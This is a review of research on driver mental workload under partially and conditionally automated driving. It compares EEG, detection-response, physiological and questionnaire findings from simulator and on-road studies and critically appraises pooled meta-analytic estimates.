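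The average P3a was 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 in Level 2 and 0.92 in Level 3. It was significantly lower in both automated modes than in manual driving, but the evidence is stronger for Level 3 (*p* = .011) than for Level 2 (*p* = .045, just under the usual .05 threshold). The researchers did not compare the two automated modes with each other, so the small gap between them may not reflect a real difference. They acknowledged that their recordings were noisy.

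### Two readings of the weaker response

The traditional explanation for a small P3a is that the main task has used up the attention the sound would otherwise have drawn. If this is right, supervising a Level 2 car takes more attention than driving it. That would fit the theory that monitoring is hard work, and would suggest that participants underestimated the load of supervising when they rated the two about the same.

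The P3a was at least as small in Level 3 as in Level 2, even though participants in Level 3 did not have to watch the road and rated it as by far the easiest mode. It is hard to see what could have been using up their attention, unless it was the excitement of a first ride in a self-driving car.

Figalová and colleagues therefore proposed that drivers withdraw attention from their surroundings when the car is driving. Someone who is steering has reason to listen for horns, engines and other outside sounds, which may make them more responsive to sounds in general. When the car steers, those sounds matter less, so the brain responds to them less. Figalová and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cahn and Polich in which experienced meditators had a smaller P3a to distracting sounds while meditating. Meditation doesn't overload people with work, so a weak response doesn't always mean that a person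 has no attention to spare.

Unlike the traditional explanation, withdrawal explains the results for both automated modes. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the data. They had predicted that the P3a would be about the same in Level 2 as in manual driving and larger in Level 3, and both predictions failed. They said their experiment could not reliably distinguish between the two explanations. The causes could also differ between the modes, with supervision using up attention in Level 2 and relaxation reducing it in Level 3.

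Sleepiness could partly explain the smaller P3a in Level 3. In the earlier report by Figalová and colleagues, the 23 drivers rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale in Level 3 than in manual driving. Their EEG recordings also showed more alpha activity, which fits with drowsiness, and less theta activity, a slower rhythm that tends to increase with mental work. Neither the sleepiness ratings nor these rhythms differed significantly between Level 2 and manual driving, so sleepiness is less likely to explain the smaller P3a in Level 2.

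Other experiments with sounds have produced conflicting results. van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, found the opposite order in a desktop simulator. Their 18 students had an average P3a of 10.3 microvolts while looking at a still picture of the road, 7.8 while watching the car drive itself and 6.2 while driving manually. The two experiments recorded and processed the signals differently, so only the order of the conditions can be compared. The simulator results fit the traditional explanation well, since the students responded less to the sounds when they had more to do.

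Figalová and colleagues mainly attributed the disagreement to simulators being artificial. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* also reports a simulator experiment, and its result was closer to theirs. Twenty drivers new to automation pressed a button whenever they heard a target tone. Their P3, a related brain response measured further back on the head, was smaller in partially automated driving than in manual driving. They also rated partial automation as less mentally demanding, so supervision is unlikely to have overloaded them. Despite the smaller P3, they detected almost all the tones in both modes and responded no more slowly with partial automation.

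The difficulty of the manual driving may matter more than whether it takes place in a simulator. The students in the experiment by van der Heiden and colleagues had to join and leave a motorway with other cars on it, which probably left them less attention for the sounds. Driving laps of an empty track, or along a quiet rural road as in the experiment with the target tones, is easier and may keep people alert without using up their attention. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by varying only the difficulty of the manual driving.

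The safety implications of a smaller P3a are also unclear. Figalová and colleagues warned that drivers who pay less attention to their surroundings may be less aware of what is happening on the road. But the researchers played laughs and helicopter sounds through headphones and told participants to ignore them. A driver may respond weakly because she is concentrating, perhaps rightly, on the car's position in its lane, or because her mind is wandering. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to use sounds that matter on the road, such as a siren or a bicycle bell, and track whether the driver looks in the right direction.

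## Experiments on public roads and with hands-free systems

Some experiments on public roads found that workload rose with Level 2, others found that it fell, and the largest found almost no change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who was driving and what the researchers measured.

### Tesla owners and newcomers on Dutch motorways

For *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S with an early version of Autopilot in March 2017. Eight were Tesla owners, nearly all of whom used Autopilot every day. The other eight had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control.

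Everyone drove with and without Autopilot on two motorways. One was part of Amsterdam's busy ring road, where the researchers asked drivers to keep to the right-hand lane as much as possible, so they constantly met traffic joining and leaving. The other was a quiet, straight stretch between Almere and Lelystad, where most drivers followed a lorry at about 85 km/h. Each drive lasted about ten minutes, and for half of it drivers also did the detection response task (DRT), responding to tones. Afterwards they filled in the unweighted NASA-TLX.

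| Drivers and road | Rated workload, manual (0–100) | Rated workload, Level 2 | DRT response, manual (ms) | DRT response, Level 2 (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Owners, busy ring road | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 | 548 |
| Owners, quiet motorway | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 | 379 |
| Newcomers, busy ring road | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 | 532 |
| Newcomers, quiet motorway | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 | 451 |

Owners rated their workload about 23 points lower with Autopilot than without it (*p* = .003). The difference for newcomers was only about 2 points (*p* = .70). The two groups rated manual driving fairly similarly, so the owners differed in finding supervision easier.

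Drivers' button presses, however, were 38 milliseconds slower on average with Autopilot on, and the owners slowed too. Most of the slowing occurred on the ring road (64 milliseconds, against 13 on the quiet motorway), although the difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .065). For comparison, the international standard for the DRT reports that ordinary driving slows responses by about 52 milliseconds compared with not driving. On the ring road, owners felt about half as loaded with Autopilot on, but they seemed to have less attention to spare.

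Stapel and colleagues concluded that drivers underestimate how much attention careful monitoring takes. They doubted that boredom explained the slow responses, because drivers did not report feeling sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not get slower over time, and the delay was largest in busy traffic, where boredom is least likely. This reasoning is fairly convincing for ten-minute drives, but it may not hold for long ones.

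The owners' low ratings are harder to interpret. The researchers recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, and people who like their car may give it good marks on any questionnaire. One owner also worked as the experiment's safety instructor and had watched eight other participants before taking part himself. The ratings cover only seven owners and the response times only six, because of missing data.

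### One Utah experiment in three publications

The largest on-road experiment is the University of Utah study of 71 drivers new to Level 2. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published a full report on it in 2020. Lohani and colleagues then published the results for heart activity and the DRT, and McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023) published those for brain activity in *This is your brain on autopilot*. All three publications describe the same experiment, though a reader could easily mistake them for three separate studies that agree.

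The AAA Foundation, Lohani and colleagues, and McDonnell and colleagues almost certainly describe the same people. The first two both report 39 younger drivers (mean age 28.82, 13 women) and 32 older ones (mean age 52.72, 12 women). McDonnell and colleagues also had 39 younger and 32 older drivers, in the same four cars on the same two interstates. Their mean ages differ from the others by half a year or less, which could be due to how the researchers calculated them. McDonnell and colleagues count 192 test sessions. The AAA Foundation doesn't give that total, but its figures add up to it, since 24 people drove all four cars, 19 drove three, 11 drove two and 17 drove one.

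The three publications therefore amount to one experiment with several measures. Consistent results across measures are useful, but they don't show that the finding would hold for another group of drivers. Pooled analyses of on-road studies, such as *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (2025), need to count these drivers only once.

An earlier pilot by Lohani and colleagues, with 28 young drivers in three cars on a straight section of interstate, also showed no difference between the modes. It used a separate sample but came from the same laboratory and used much the same method. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, looked at how drivers' responses changed over time. It also used four cars, and McDonnell and Strayer worked on both this paper and the Utah study. It may have used the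 same 71 drivers, but this is unconfirmed, so it is safer not to treat its results as an independent replication.

### How strong is the Utah evidence for no difference?

The three publications cover the same drivers, but their results differ somewhat. The AAA Foundation reports that with Level 2 on, drivers responded more slowly to the DRT, missed more signals and had weaker alpha activity at the back of the head. These differences were statistically significant but tiny, and explained at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure. Lohani and colleagues found no significant slowing on the DRT (*p* = .10), and McDonnell and colleagues found no detectable change in alpha activity, or in theta activity at the front of the head.

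The most likely reason is a difference in analysis. Lohani and colleagues removed extreme values first and averaged the two interstates together. Such choices can determine whether a very small effect is statistically significant. In their averages, responses were slower with Level 2 in seven of the eight combinations of age group and car, and about 14 milliseconds slower overall. That is close to the 13 milliseconds that Stapel and colleagues found on their quiet motorway. The results of the two experiments seem to differ mainly in busy traffic.

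Lohani and colleagues describe their results as "extreme evidence" that automation makes no difference, based on Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. For the DRT, the model without automation predicted the data about 5,000 times better. But the other model allowed automation to have a different effect for each age group in each car, and Bayes factors penalise complicated models heavily. The result is therefore much weaker evidence against a small slowing that is the same for everyone.

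The heart results are also of limited use because of how they were calculated. The researchers subtracted each driver's average for the first two minutes of a drive from the average for the remaining 18. According to the AAA Foundation, the only difference in the first two minutes was that the DRT had not yet begun, so drivers using Level 2 presumably already had it switched on. If the system raised or lowered their heart rate from the start, the subtraction would have removed most of that effect. The adjusted results mostly reflect the addition of the DRT and the passage of time.

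The drivers did not fill in a NASA-TLX, so the experiment cannot show whether newcomers *feel* less loaded with Level 2. The nearest evidence is a questionnaire in which they mildly agreed that they could relax with the system on (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5) but were neutral about whether it reduced the stress of driving (3.2). The researchers also discarded stretches where drivers had to deal with something unusual, such as debris or an emergency vehicle. This made the comparison between modes fairer, but the results describe only calm supervision and exclude some of the moments when a driver has to step in.

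### A newer Tesla in Ontario

In *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, Biondi and Jajo had 30 people from the University of Windsor, with an average age of 22, drive a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on Ontario's Highway 401 for about 40 minutes with Autopilot on and about 40 minutes with it off. The researchers expected workload to be lower with Autopilot on.

Level 2 did not clearly make driving less demanding. Responses to the DRT were 10 milliseconds faster with Level 2, but the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The heart-rate result is firmer than Utah's. Biondi and Jajo measured their baseline in a parked car, so subtracting it could not remove a difference between the modes. The heart-rate data were about eight times as likely if there was no difference.

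The workload ratings were less conclusive than Biondi and Jajo suggest. On scales from 1 to 21, drivers rated mental demand at 9.9 in manual driving and 8.5 with Level 2, and effort at 9.4 and 7.5. The researchers count both results as evidence of no difference, but the Bayes factors (0.57 and 0.80) are close to 1, so the data hardly favour either conclusion. There was weak evidence that Level 2 was less physically demanding (5.2, against 7.7 in manual driving). Ratings of frustration and time pressure were slightly higher with Level 2. The average across all six scales fell from 7.7 in manual driving to 7.2 with Level 2, which is about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

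Some of the frustration may have come from roadworks. Several drivers said the car drove smoothly until it reached a construction zone, where it became "jolty" because it could no longer detect the lane markings properly. One driver said they would never consider buying a Tesla.

The clearest change was in where drivers looked. With Level 2 on, they spent about 8% of the drive looking away from the road ahead, compared with 4% in manual driving. Most of the increase went to the touchscreen, and the longest glance at it rose from about two seconds to four. Biondi and Jajo interpret this as drivers becoming comfortable enough to pay less attention to the road. That may be right, but some of those glances were probably part of supervising the car, because the touchscreen also shows what the automation is doing, and the researchers had switched off the radio and told drivers not to use the screen.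 Whether drivers were checking the system or had lost interest in the road matters for workload, although a four-second glance is dangerous either way.

### Smaller and older experiments

Two small experiments found higher workload ratings with automation. *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2023) tested three cars with Level 2 features on highways and in urban areas. Drivers rated Level 2 as more demanding than manual driving. Ratings were also higher in urban areas than on highways, and among less experienced drivers. The study had only eight drivers, so one or two who disliked the systems could have shifted the averages substantially, and Kim and colleagues urge caution.

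Stapel and colleagues describe an on-road experiment by Banks and Stanton (2016) in which untrained newcomers rated their workload at 42% with automation and 27% without. The drivers had to carry out three lateral manoeuvres and answer an interviewer's questions along the way, and they reported problems with how the car behaved. Stapel and colleagues class the car as supervised automation, but it was a prototype, so it is unclear how closely it resembles the Level 2 cars people can buy. The experiment is better evidence about learning to use an unfinished system in demanding conditions than about commuting on a motorway.

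Other results suggest that automation makes driving less demanding, at least for some drivers. In a 2016 field study by Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum, which Stapel and colleagues also describe, people drove a Mercedes-Benz E-Class in congested traffic manually, with adaptive cruise control alone, and with both adaptive cruise control and steering assistance. Drivers who already knew adaptive cruise control took on more non-driving tasks when the automation was on, especially at low speeds, while the others behaved the same in every mode. The extra tasks suggest that drivers who knew the system had more attention to spare, or at least believed they did.

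In 2018, Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher had newcomers and owners do a visual task while driving a Volvo S90. Drivers rated their mental effort lower with Level 2 (67%, against 79% without it), but they made a higher proportion of errors on the visual task, even though they looked at it for longer at a time. Like the Tesla owners in the Netherlands, these drivers felt some relief but did not do better on another task.

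| Experiment | Drivers | Cars and roads | Measures | Level 2 compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and Stanton, 2016 | Newcomers | Prototype, short trip | NASA-TLX | Higher ratings |
| Naujoks and colleagues, 2016 | With and without experience of adaptive cruise control | Mercedes-Benz E-Class, congested traffic | Uptake of non-driving tasks | More tasks, but only among experienced drivers |
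| Solís-Marcos and colleagues, 2018 | Newcomers and owners | Volvo S90 | Ratings, visual task | Lower ratings of effort, more errors |
| Stapel and colleagues | 8 owners, 8 newcomers | Tesla Model S, busy and quiet motorways | NASA-TLX, DRT, heart activity | Lower ratings for owners only; slower DRT responses; no change in heart activity |
| Utah: AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Lohani and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues | 71 newcomers | Cadillac CT6, Nissan Rogue, Tesla Model 3 and Volvo XC90, two interstates | DRT, heart and brain activity | Little or no change |
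| Kim and colleagues | 8 | Three cars, highway and urban | Ratings | Higher ratings |
| Biondi and Jajo | 30, mostly young | 2022 Tesla Model 3, one highway | NASA-TLX, DRT, heart activity, glances | No clear change in workload; eyes off the road for twice as long |

### What could explain the different results

For people who don't use Level 2 regularly, the ratings are more consistent than the table suggests. Ratings for Level 2 and manual driving were nearly the same in three of the studies. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers on the Stuttgart test track rated Level 2 about 2 points higher than manual driving, and the Dutch newcomers rated it about 2 points lower. Drivers in Ontario, whose experience with such systems probably varied, rated it about 3 points lower. Banks and Stanton found a large increase, but their study involved extra tasks and an imperfect prototype, and Kim and colleagues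 tested very few people.

Experience is the most likely explanation for the large drop among the Dutch owners. They had had time to learn Autopilot's limits, and they trusted it more, scoring 85% on a trust questionnaire compared with 68% for newcomers. But they had also chosen to buy the car and drove much further each year, so they probably differed from the newcomers before they ever used Autopilot. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* by testing the same people before and after six weeks of practice.

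However, inexperience does not always lead to high workload ratings. Stapel and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Heikoop and others in which professional drivers new to automatic steering rated their workload in a Tesla at only 19% on average. The drivers had practised for 30 minutes on a test track. On the highway, they followed another car and, for part of the trip, counted bridges.

Heavier traffic could explain why DRT responses slowed so much more on Amsterdam's ring road, but Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference between a Utah interstate that carried about 175,000 vehicles a day and one that carried about 19,000. The number of vehicles may matter less than how often they get in the driver's way. On the ring road, drivers kept to the lane that other cars use to join and leave. The busy Utah interstate had four or five lanes in each direction, and the researchers left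 out some stretches of heavy traffic.

The make of car seems to matter less, at least in the Utah experiment, where the effect of automation did not differ significantly among the four cars. But those cars were 2018 and 2019 models, and the Dutch Tesla was older. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes, which could make supervising them less tiring or tempt drivers to stop. The Ontario experiment used a 2022 car and found much the same workload as the Utah one, but it tested only one model.

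Partial automation often looks more restful in simulators than on real roads. Stapel and colleagues suspect this is because drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt. Brain recordings partly fit this explanation. *Mind the road*, a simulator experiment, reports stronger alpha, theta and beta activity in partially automated driving than in manual driving, and attributes the difference to drivers being less engaged. McDonnell and colleagues found no such change in alpha or theta on real interstates.

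An experimenter sat in the car in the Dutch, Utah and Ontario experiments. Drivers are likely to supervise the automation more carefully when someone is watching, which would keep their workload up. Talking can also add to workload. Drivers in the Dutch experiment were free to chat, and their DRT responses were 240 milliseconds slower while they were speaking, a far bigger effect than Autopilot's. Excluding those responses did not change the overall pattern.

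The researchers in these three experiments also decided when the system would be on. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 65% of the Utah drivers were uncomfortable handing over control on curvy and hilly roads and 54% in heavy traffic, yet they had to use the system on a curvy interstate and on a busy one. Given the choice, many would have switched it off there. Assigning the mode allows a fair comparison on a given road, but it cannot show how much relief drivers get when they use the system only where they want to.

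### Taking the hands off the wheel

Hands-free systems remove the last physical part of the driving task, so drivers might expect more relief from them. The Utah experiment included a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system. But Lohani and colleagues asked participants to keep their hands on the wheel in every car, and participants answered the DRT by pressing a switch against the wheel. The Cadillac results therefore don't show whether driving hands-free is less demanding.

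Researchers at the University of Leeds have studied hands-off driving in a simulator with a real car body inside a moving dome. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive along an urban road at 30 mph, both manually and with their hands off the wheel while the system steered and controlled the speed. The researchers warned participants that the system could not detect or respond to hazards. Each drive included six potential hazards, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and three of them developed into real hazards that the driver had to avoid.

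Participants looked at the hazards about as early with the automation on as when driving manually, but they acted later. When a pedestrian stepped out from the left, manual drivers typically began to brake or steer about 0.6 seconds before the danger developed, while drivers supervising the automation typically began about 0.4 seconds after. For the other two real hazards, the delay was about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels more than 13 metres in a second.

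Lee and colleagues expected drivers relieved of steering to use the spare attention to spot hazards sooner, but they found no consistent improvement. Supervising the automation may have used up the attention that steering had freed. Or the hazards may have been easy enough to spot in either mode, as the researchers suggest. They did not measure workload, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

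The experiment also doesn't show that taking the hands off the wheel caused the delay, because nobody drove with the automation on and their hands on the wheel. Drivers may have needed time to reach for the wheel, or they may have waited for the car to act despite the warning. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hussain, Large and Harvey in which drivers reacted faster to an unannounced failure when their hands were already on the wheel, which suggests that hand position explains at least part of the delay. The delay would probably also be less dangerous in a production car, since most Level 2 cars will often brake for a hazard on their own.

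A second Leeds experiment did measure mental load, but without a manual drive for comparison. In *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 38 people who supervised a hands-off system, with and without a memory task that involved recalling numbers they had heard shortly before. Their pupils were wider on average during the memory task. Pupil size can therefore reveal extra mental load in hands-off driving, at least in a simulator with constant lighting. In Ontario, where daylight and passing shadows also affect the pupils, Biondi and Jajo's pupil-size results were inconclusive.

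In *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used a wristband to record one main driver over 26 sessions in a Level 2 car on real roads. They trained software to use pulse, skin and movement signals to recognise which of four kinds of situation the driver was in, and it was right 60% of the time. Such software might eventually help a car detect when its driver is under strain, but the experiment did not test whether Level 2 reduces that strain.

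None of the experiments described here measured workload on a public road with drivers' hands off the wheel, and none tested a system that follows a navigation route, changes lanes by itself and makes turns in a city. The evidence on such systems comes mainly from the interviews in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, in which Tesla owners found the more capable FSD Beta more demanding to supervise than Autopilot. Applying the motorway results to these systems would be a guess, because they take over more of the driving but work in places where a mistake can come from any direction and drivers have less time to catch it.

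## What the studies show when pooled

A single experiment with 16 or 30 drivers can easily miss a modest change in workload or exaggerate one. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which should give a more precise estimate. The two meta-analyses most directly relevant to automation and workload seem at first to contradict each other.

### Large relief in early simulator studies

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the average rating was 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in what the paper called highly automated driving. All 15 studies that compared manual with highly automated driving found lower ratings with the automation. Drivers given a task on an in-car display completed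 more than two and a half times as many items when the car was highly automated.

The 22.7% does not apply to Level 2, mainly because the driver's job was different. De Winter and colleagues describe highly automated driving as a stage, close to Level 3, at which drivers no longer have to monitor the road permanently and the car warns them before handing back control. They class the Level 2 cars then on sale separately because drivers of those cars had to keep watching. They also mention an experiment by Omae and others in which 30 people tried an automated car and 23 said they would not want to use one if they had to supervise it.

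The category was looser than this description. The review accepted any system that steered and controlled speed together, so it probably included some supervised driving too. The setting was also unlike a commute, since only one of the 15 comparisons took place in a real vehicle, a military truck. In that comparison, the ratings fell from 51% to 40%.

The size of the average drop also depends heavily on simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, which supply six of the 15 comparisons. Drivers in these experiments had to compare figures on an in-car display whenever they could spare the attention. The drivers' ratings fell by an average of 46 points in these six comparisons, and by about 10 points in the other nine.

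### A pooled estimate for Level 2

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) included only studies that compared manual driving with Level 2. The search covered peer-reviewed articles published between January 2010 and May 2024 and found 41 suitable studies with 1,482 participants. Some of these studies covered only where drivers looked or what else they did. The workload results come from 26 samples of drivers, half of them on real roads and half in simulators.

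The studies measured workload on different scales, so Vasta and Biondi converted each result to a standardised mean change (SMC), the difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving in standard deviations. An SMC of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive SMC means workload was higher in manual driving, so Level 2 brought relief, and a negative one means it was higher with Level 2.

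| Measure | Pooled SMC | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All measures together | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 | No clear difference |
| Drivers' ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 | Leans towards relief, but not significant |
| Physiological | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 | No clear difference |
| Behavioural (nearly all DRT response times) | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 | Slightly higher workload with Level 2 |

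Suppose the standard deviation of drivers' ratings is 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The SMC of 0.226 would then mean that drivers rated Level 2 about 4.5 points lower than manual driving, with an interval from about 1 point higher to 10 points lower. On the same scale, drivers on the Stuttgart test track would have reported about 12 points of relief with Level 3.

The results differed significantly by type of measure, so the average across all measures is hard to interpret. Ratings tended to show lower demand with automation and response times tended to show higher demand, as they did among the Tesla owners in the Netherlands. Combining them partly cancels out both effects.

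These measures may also capture different things. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, reanalysed the data from the 71 Utah drivers. Each measure was fairly consistent for a given driver from one test session to the next, but a driver's heart rate was almost unrelated to her brain activity or DRT responses. They concluded that cognitive demand has several dimensions. If so, an average change of zero across them does not mean that each one stayed the same.

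Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload results between road and simulator studies. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Level 2 looks restful only in simulators, though with 13 samples of each kind they could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Relief when drivers have something else to do

The ratings varied between studies by much more than chance would produce, so Vasta and Biondi looked for a reason. In the five studies where drivers had a non-driving task in both modes, the SMC was 0.578 (95% interval 0.308 to 0.847), a drop of nearly 12 points with Level 2 if the standard deviation is 20. In the twelve studies without such a task, the SMC was 0.059 (−0.262 to 0.381), or about 1 point.

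A plausible explanation is that drivers feel relief from automation when something else competes for their attention. A driver matching figures on a screen must keep breaking off to steer, and a car that holds its lane removes those interruptions. The very large drops in workload that Young and Stanton found fit this explanation well.

This is mostly relief that Level 2 drivers aren't supposed to take, because they still have to watch the road. A task on a screen gets easier partly because they stop looking at the road.

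The finding is also fairly tentative. It rests on five studies, and Vasta and Biondi tested the explanation after seeing how much the ratings varied. Studies with a non-driving task may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of road. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to do a non-driving task or not would be better evidence.

Any advantage may also be temporary. In *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the DRT, pupil size and brain activity to measure workload while people talked on the phone and drove either manually or with Level 2. Workload in the two modes became more similar as the drive went on, whether the conversation was simple or complex.

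### Where drivers look and what else they do

Drivers' gaze changed more than their workload did. Across 17 samples, Vasta and Biondi found an SMC of −0.513 (95% interval −0.733 to −0.294). A negative number means drivers looked less at things relevant to driving, or more at other things, with Level 2 on. Some of this change may reflect supervision, because glances at the instrument panel increased (−0.655). But drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors (−0.620) and more at other places off the road (−0.395).

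The evidence that drivers take on more non-driving tasks with Level 2 is weaker. The pooled SMC was −0.281 (−0.513 to −0.050), where negative values again mean more of these tasks with Level 2. Most of the effect comes from three simulator samples, which had an SMC of −0.756. In the seven on-road samples, the SMC was −0.109 and the interval included zero. Vasta and Biondi point out that researchers monitored the drivers or restricted phone use in most of these studies, so people might take on more non-driving tasks when alone.

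They suggest that drivers look around or take on other tasks to avoid boredom, which could explain why workload hardly changes while glances do. If that were the main explanation, Level 2 should reduce workload most in experiments that give drivers nothing else to do, but the pooled ratings show the opposite. Drivers without an assigned task can still look out of the window or daydream, so these results don't rule out this explanation, but they give it little support.

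### What a slow response means

The most consistent evidence of higher workload with Level 2 is that drivers respond more slowly to the DRT. Vasta and Biondi coded slow responses as high workload, which is why the behavioural SMC is negative. Some researchers think that slow responses come from drivers who have disengaged. If so, the same data would be evidence of lower workload, and the SMC should be positive.

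The case for high workload rests on the standard interpretation of the test, which Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018) follow in *Detection-Response Task*. Castro, Strayer and colleagues (2019) add in *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention* that DRT results correlate well with driving outcomes, but they note that researchers have done little to test the underlying theory of limited attention. If supervising takes attention, responses should slow most when there is most to supervise, as Stapel and colleagues seem to have found on Amsterdam's ring road.

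Slow responses may also reflect disengagement, because people respond slowly when they have too little to do. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, describes performance as an upside-down U, best at a moderate workload and worse at either extreme. He compares the DRT with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people also press a button when a signal appears. Researchers use that task to detect drowsiness, because sleepy people respond more slowly.

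Biondi and his co-authors found longer response times with Level 2 and interpreted them as a sign of low workload. Biondi acknowledges that they chose this interpretation because they had decided to start from theories about automation. Other researchers found similar delays and concluded that workload had gone up.

How the delay changes during a drive might help explain it. *Underload on the Road*, a review that favours the disengagement explanation, cites an on-road experiment in which drivers responded more slowly with Level 2 than when driving manually. They were slower still in the second half of the Level 2 drive.

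In a one-hour simulator experiment, *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* reports that drivers responded about 25% more slowly with automation in the fourth and sixth of six stages, with no significant difference in the other four. According to Vasta and Biondi, alpha activity also rose with automation after 40 minutes. The late slowing and stronger alpha activity look more like fatigue than overload. But an hour of effortful monitoring could also tire drivers, so the timing alone does not rule it out as the cause.

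Recording several measures at once is more informative. If slow responses come from overload, they should occur with weaker alpha activity and probably a faster heartbeat. Lohani and colleagues found that when the Utah drivers used Level 2, slower responses occurred with stronger alpha activity, both across the same driver's sessions (a correlation of 0.19) and between drivers (0.26). Response speed had almost no relation to heart rate.

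This only slightly favours disengagement, because a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The correlations were also similar in manual driving (0.13 and 0.28), so they may only show that less attentive people respond slowly in any car. They don't explain why responses are slower with Level 2 than without it.

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, gave some drivers an occasional second task during partially automated driving. Over time, drivers generally responded more slowly, detected fewer hazards and reported stress. Those with a non-driving task declined less than those with a driving-related task or no extra task. Extra work should make an overloaded driver perform worse, so this result suggests that the others had disengaged. But the non-driving task could also have helped by giving drivers a short break from tiring monitoring. Mishler and Chen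 concluded that both disengagement and depleted mental resources contribute to the decline.

The DRT may also make drivers less bored. *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load* (Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare, 2021) found that doing the test raised people's workload ratings. It also widened their pupils about as much as adding a demanding memory task did. A driver who has to press a button every few seconds is less likely to stop paying attention than an ordinary commuter, so these experiments may underestimate disengagement in ordinary driving.

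A better test would vary how hard the car is to supervise, for example by changing the traffic, while recording DRT responses, alpha activity, glances and workload ratings. If supervision overloads drivers, their responses should slow most in heavy traffic, with weaker alpha activity and higher workload ratings. If drivers disengage, their responses should slow most on empty roads, with stronger alpha activity and more glances away from the road. Until someone runs that experiment, overload seems the more likely explanation for short drives in busy traffic, and disengagement for long, monotonous ones.

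### How far to trust the averages

Small studies produce noisy results, and publication bias means journals are more likely to publish those that find a striking difference than those that find none. Vasta and Biondi checked for this bias by testing whether less precise studies reported larger effects. They found this pattern for workload (Kendall's tau = 0.34, *p* < .001) and non-driving tasks, but not for glances. The test is not conclusive, because small studies may also report larger effects when they use different designs or measures. Vasta and Biondi also had to omit non-significant workload results from three studies that did not report enough numbers. Adding missing results like these would probably move the workload average closer to zero.

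Some drivers also appear in the analysis more than once. Vasta and Biondi treat their samples as independent, but the Utah drivers make up at least two of the 13 on-road workload samples. They probably make up a third sample too, because the study of vigilance by Biondi and colleagues also has 71 drivers, 25 of them women. Two other samples each have 30 drivers, 12 of them women, with the same mean age of 35.73, which suggests that they are also the same people. Counting each group once would leave ten on-road samples. The repetition makes the confidence interval too narrow. It also pulls the average towards zero, because the Utah publications found little or no overall difference between the modes.

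Some of the measures are doubtful signs of workload. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* contributed signs of fatigue that researchers coded from video. A driver can yawn because the drive is exhausting or because it is dull, so visible fatigue is as ambiguous as a slow response. Vasta and Biondi also describe this study inconsistently. Their table lists no difference between Level 2 and manual driving when researchers assigned the mode, but their discussion mentions a reduction with Level 2.

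They also write that stronger alpha activity usually indicates greater workload, whereas Lohani and colleagues describe the opposite. If Vasta and Biondi coded stronger alpha activity as greater workload, their alpha results have the wrong sign. The error would make little difference here, because the studies that measured alpha activity found no overall change.

The studies also measured workload differently. Some used the full NASA-TLX, while others used one of its scales or a separate question about effort. Some of the cars may not have been Level 2. De Winter and colleagues had counted two of the same papers, by Damböck and others and by Saxby and others, as highly automated driving. In the Damböck paper, ratings fell from 55% to 33%, so including it makes Level 2 look less demanding. Another experiment in the pool, by Dogan and others, has "conditionally automated driving" in its title,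 which normally means Level 3. Workload in that experiment was higher with automation, so including it makes Level 2 look more demanding.

Taken at face value, the pooled results suggest that any average difference is very small, not just that researchers haven't found one. The interval for all measures, −0.076 to 0.154, excludes even a small average effect of 0.2 in either direction, which is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result from a single experiment. But the interval is too narrow because the same drivers are counted more than once, and it combines measures that may not belong together.

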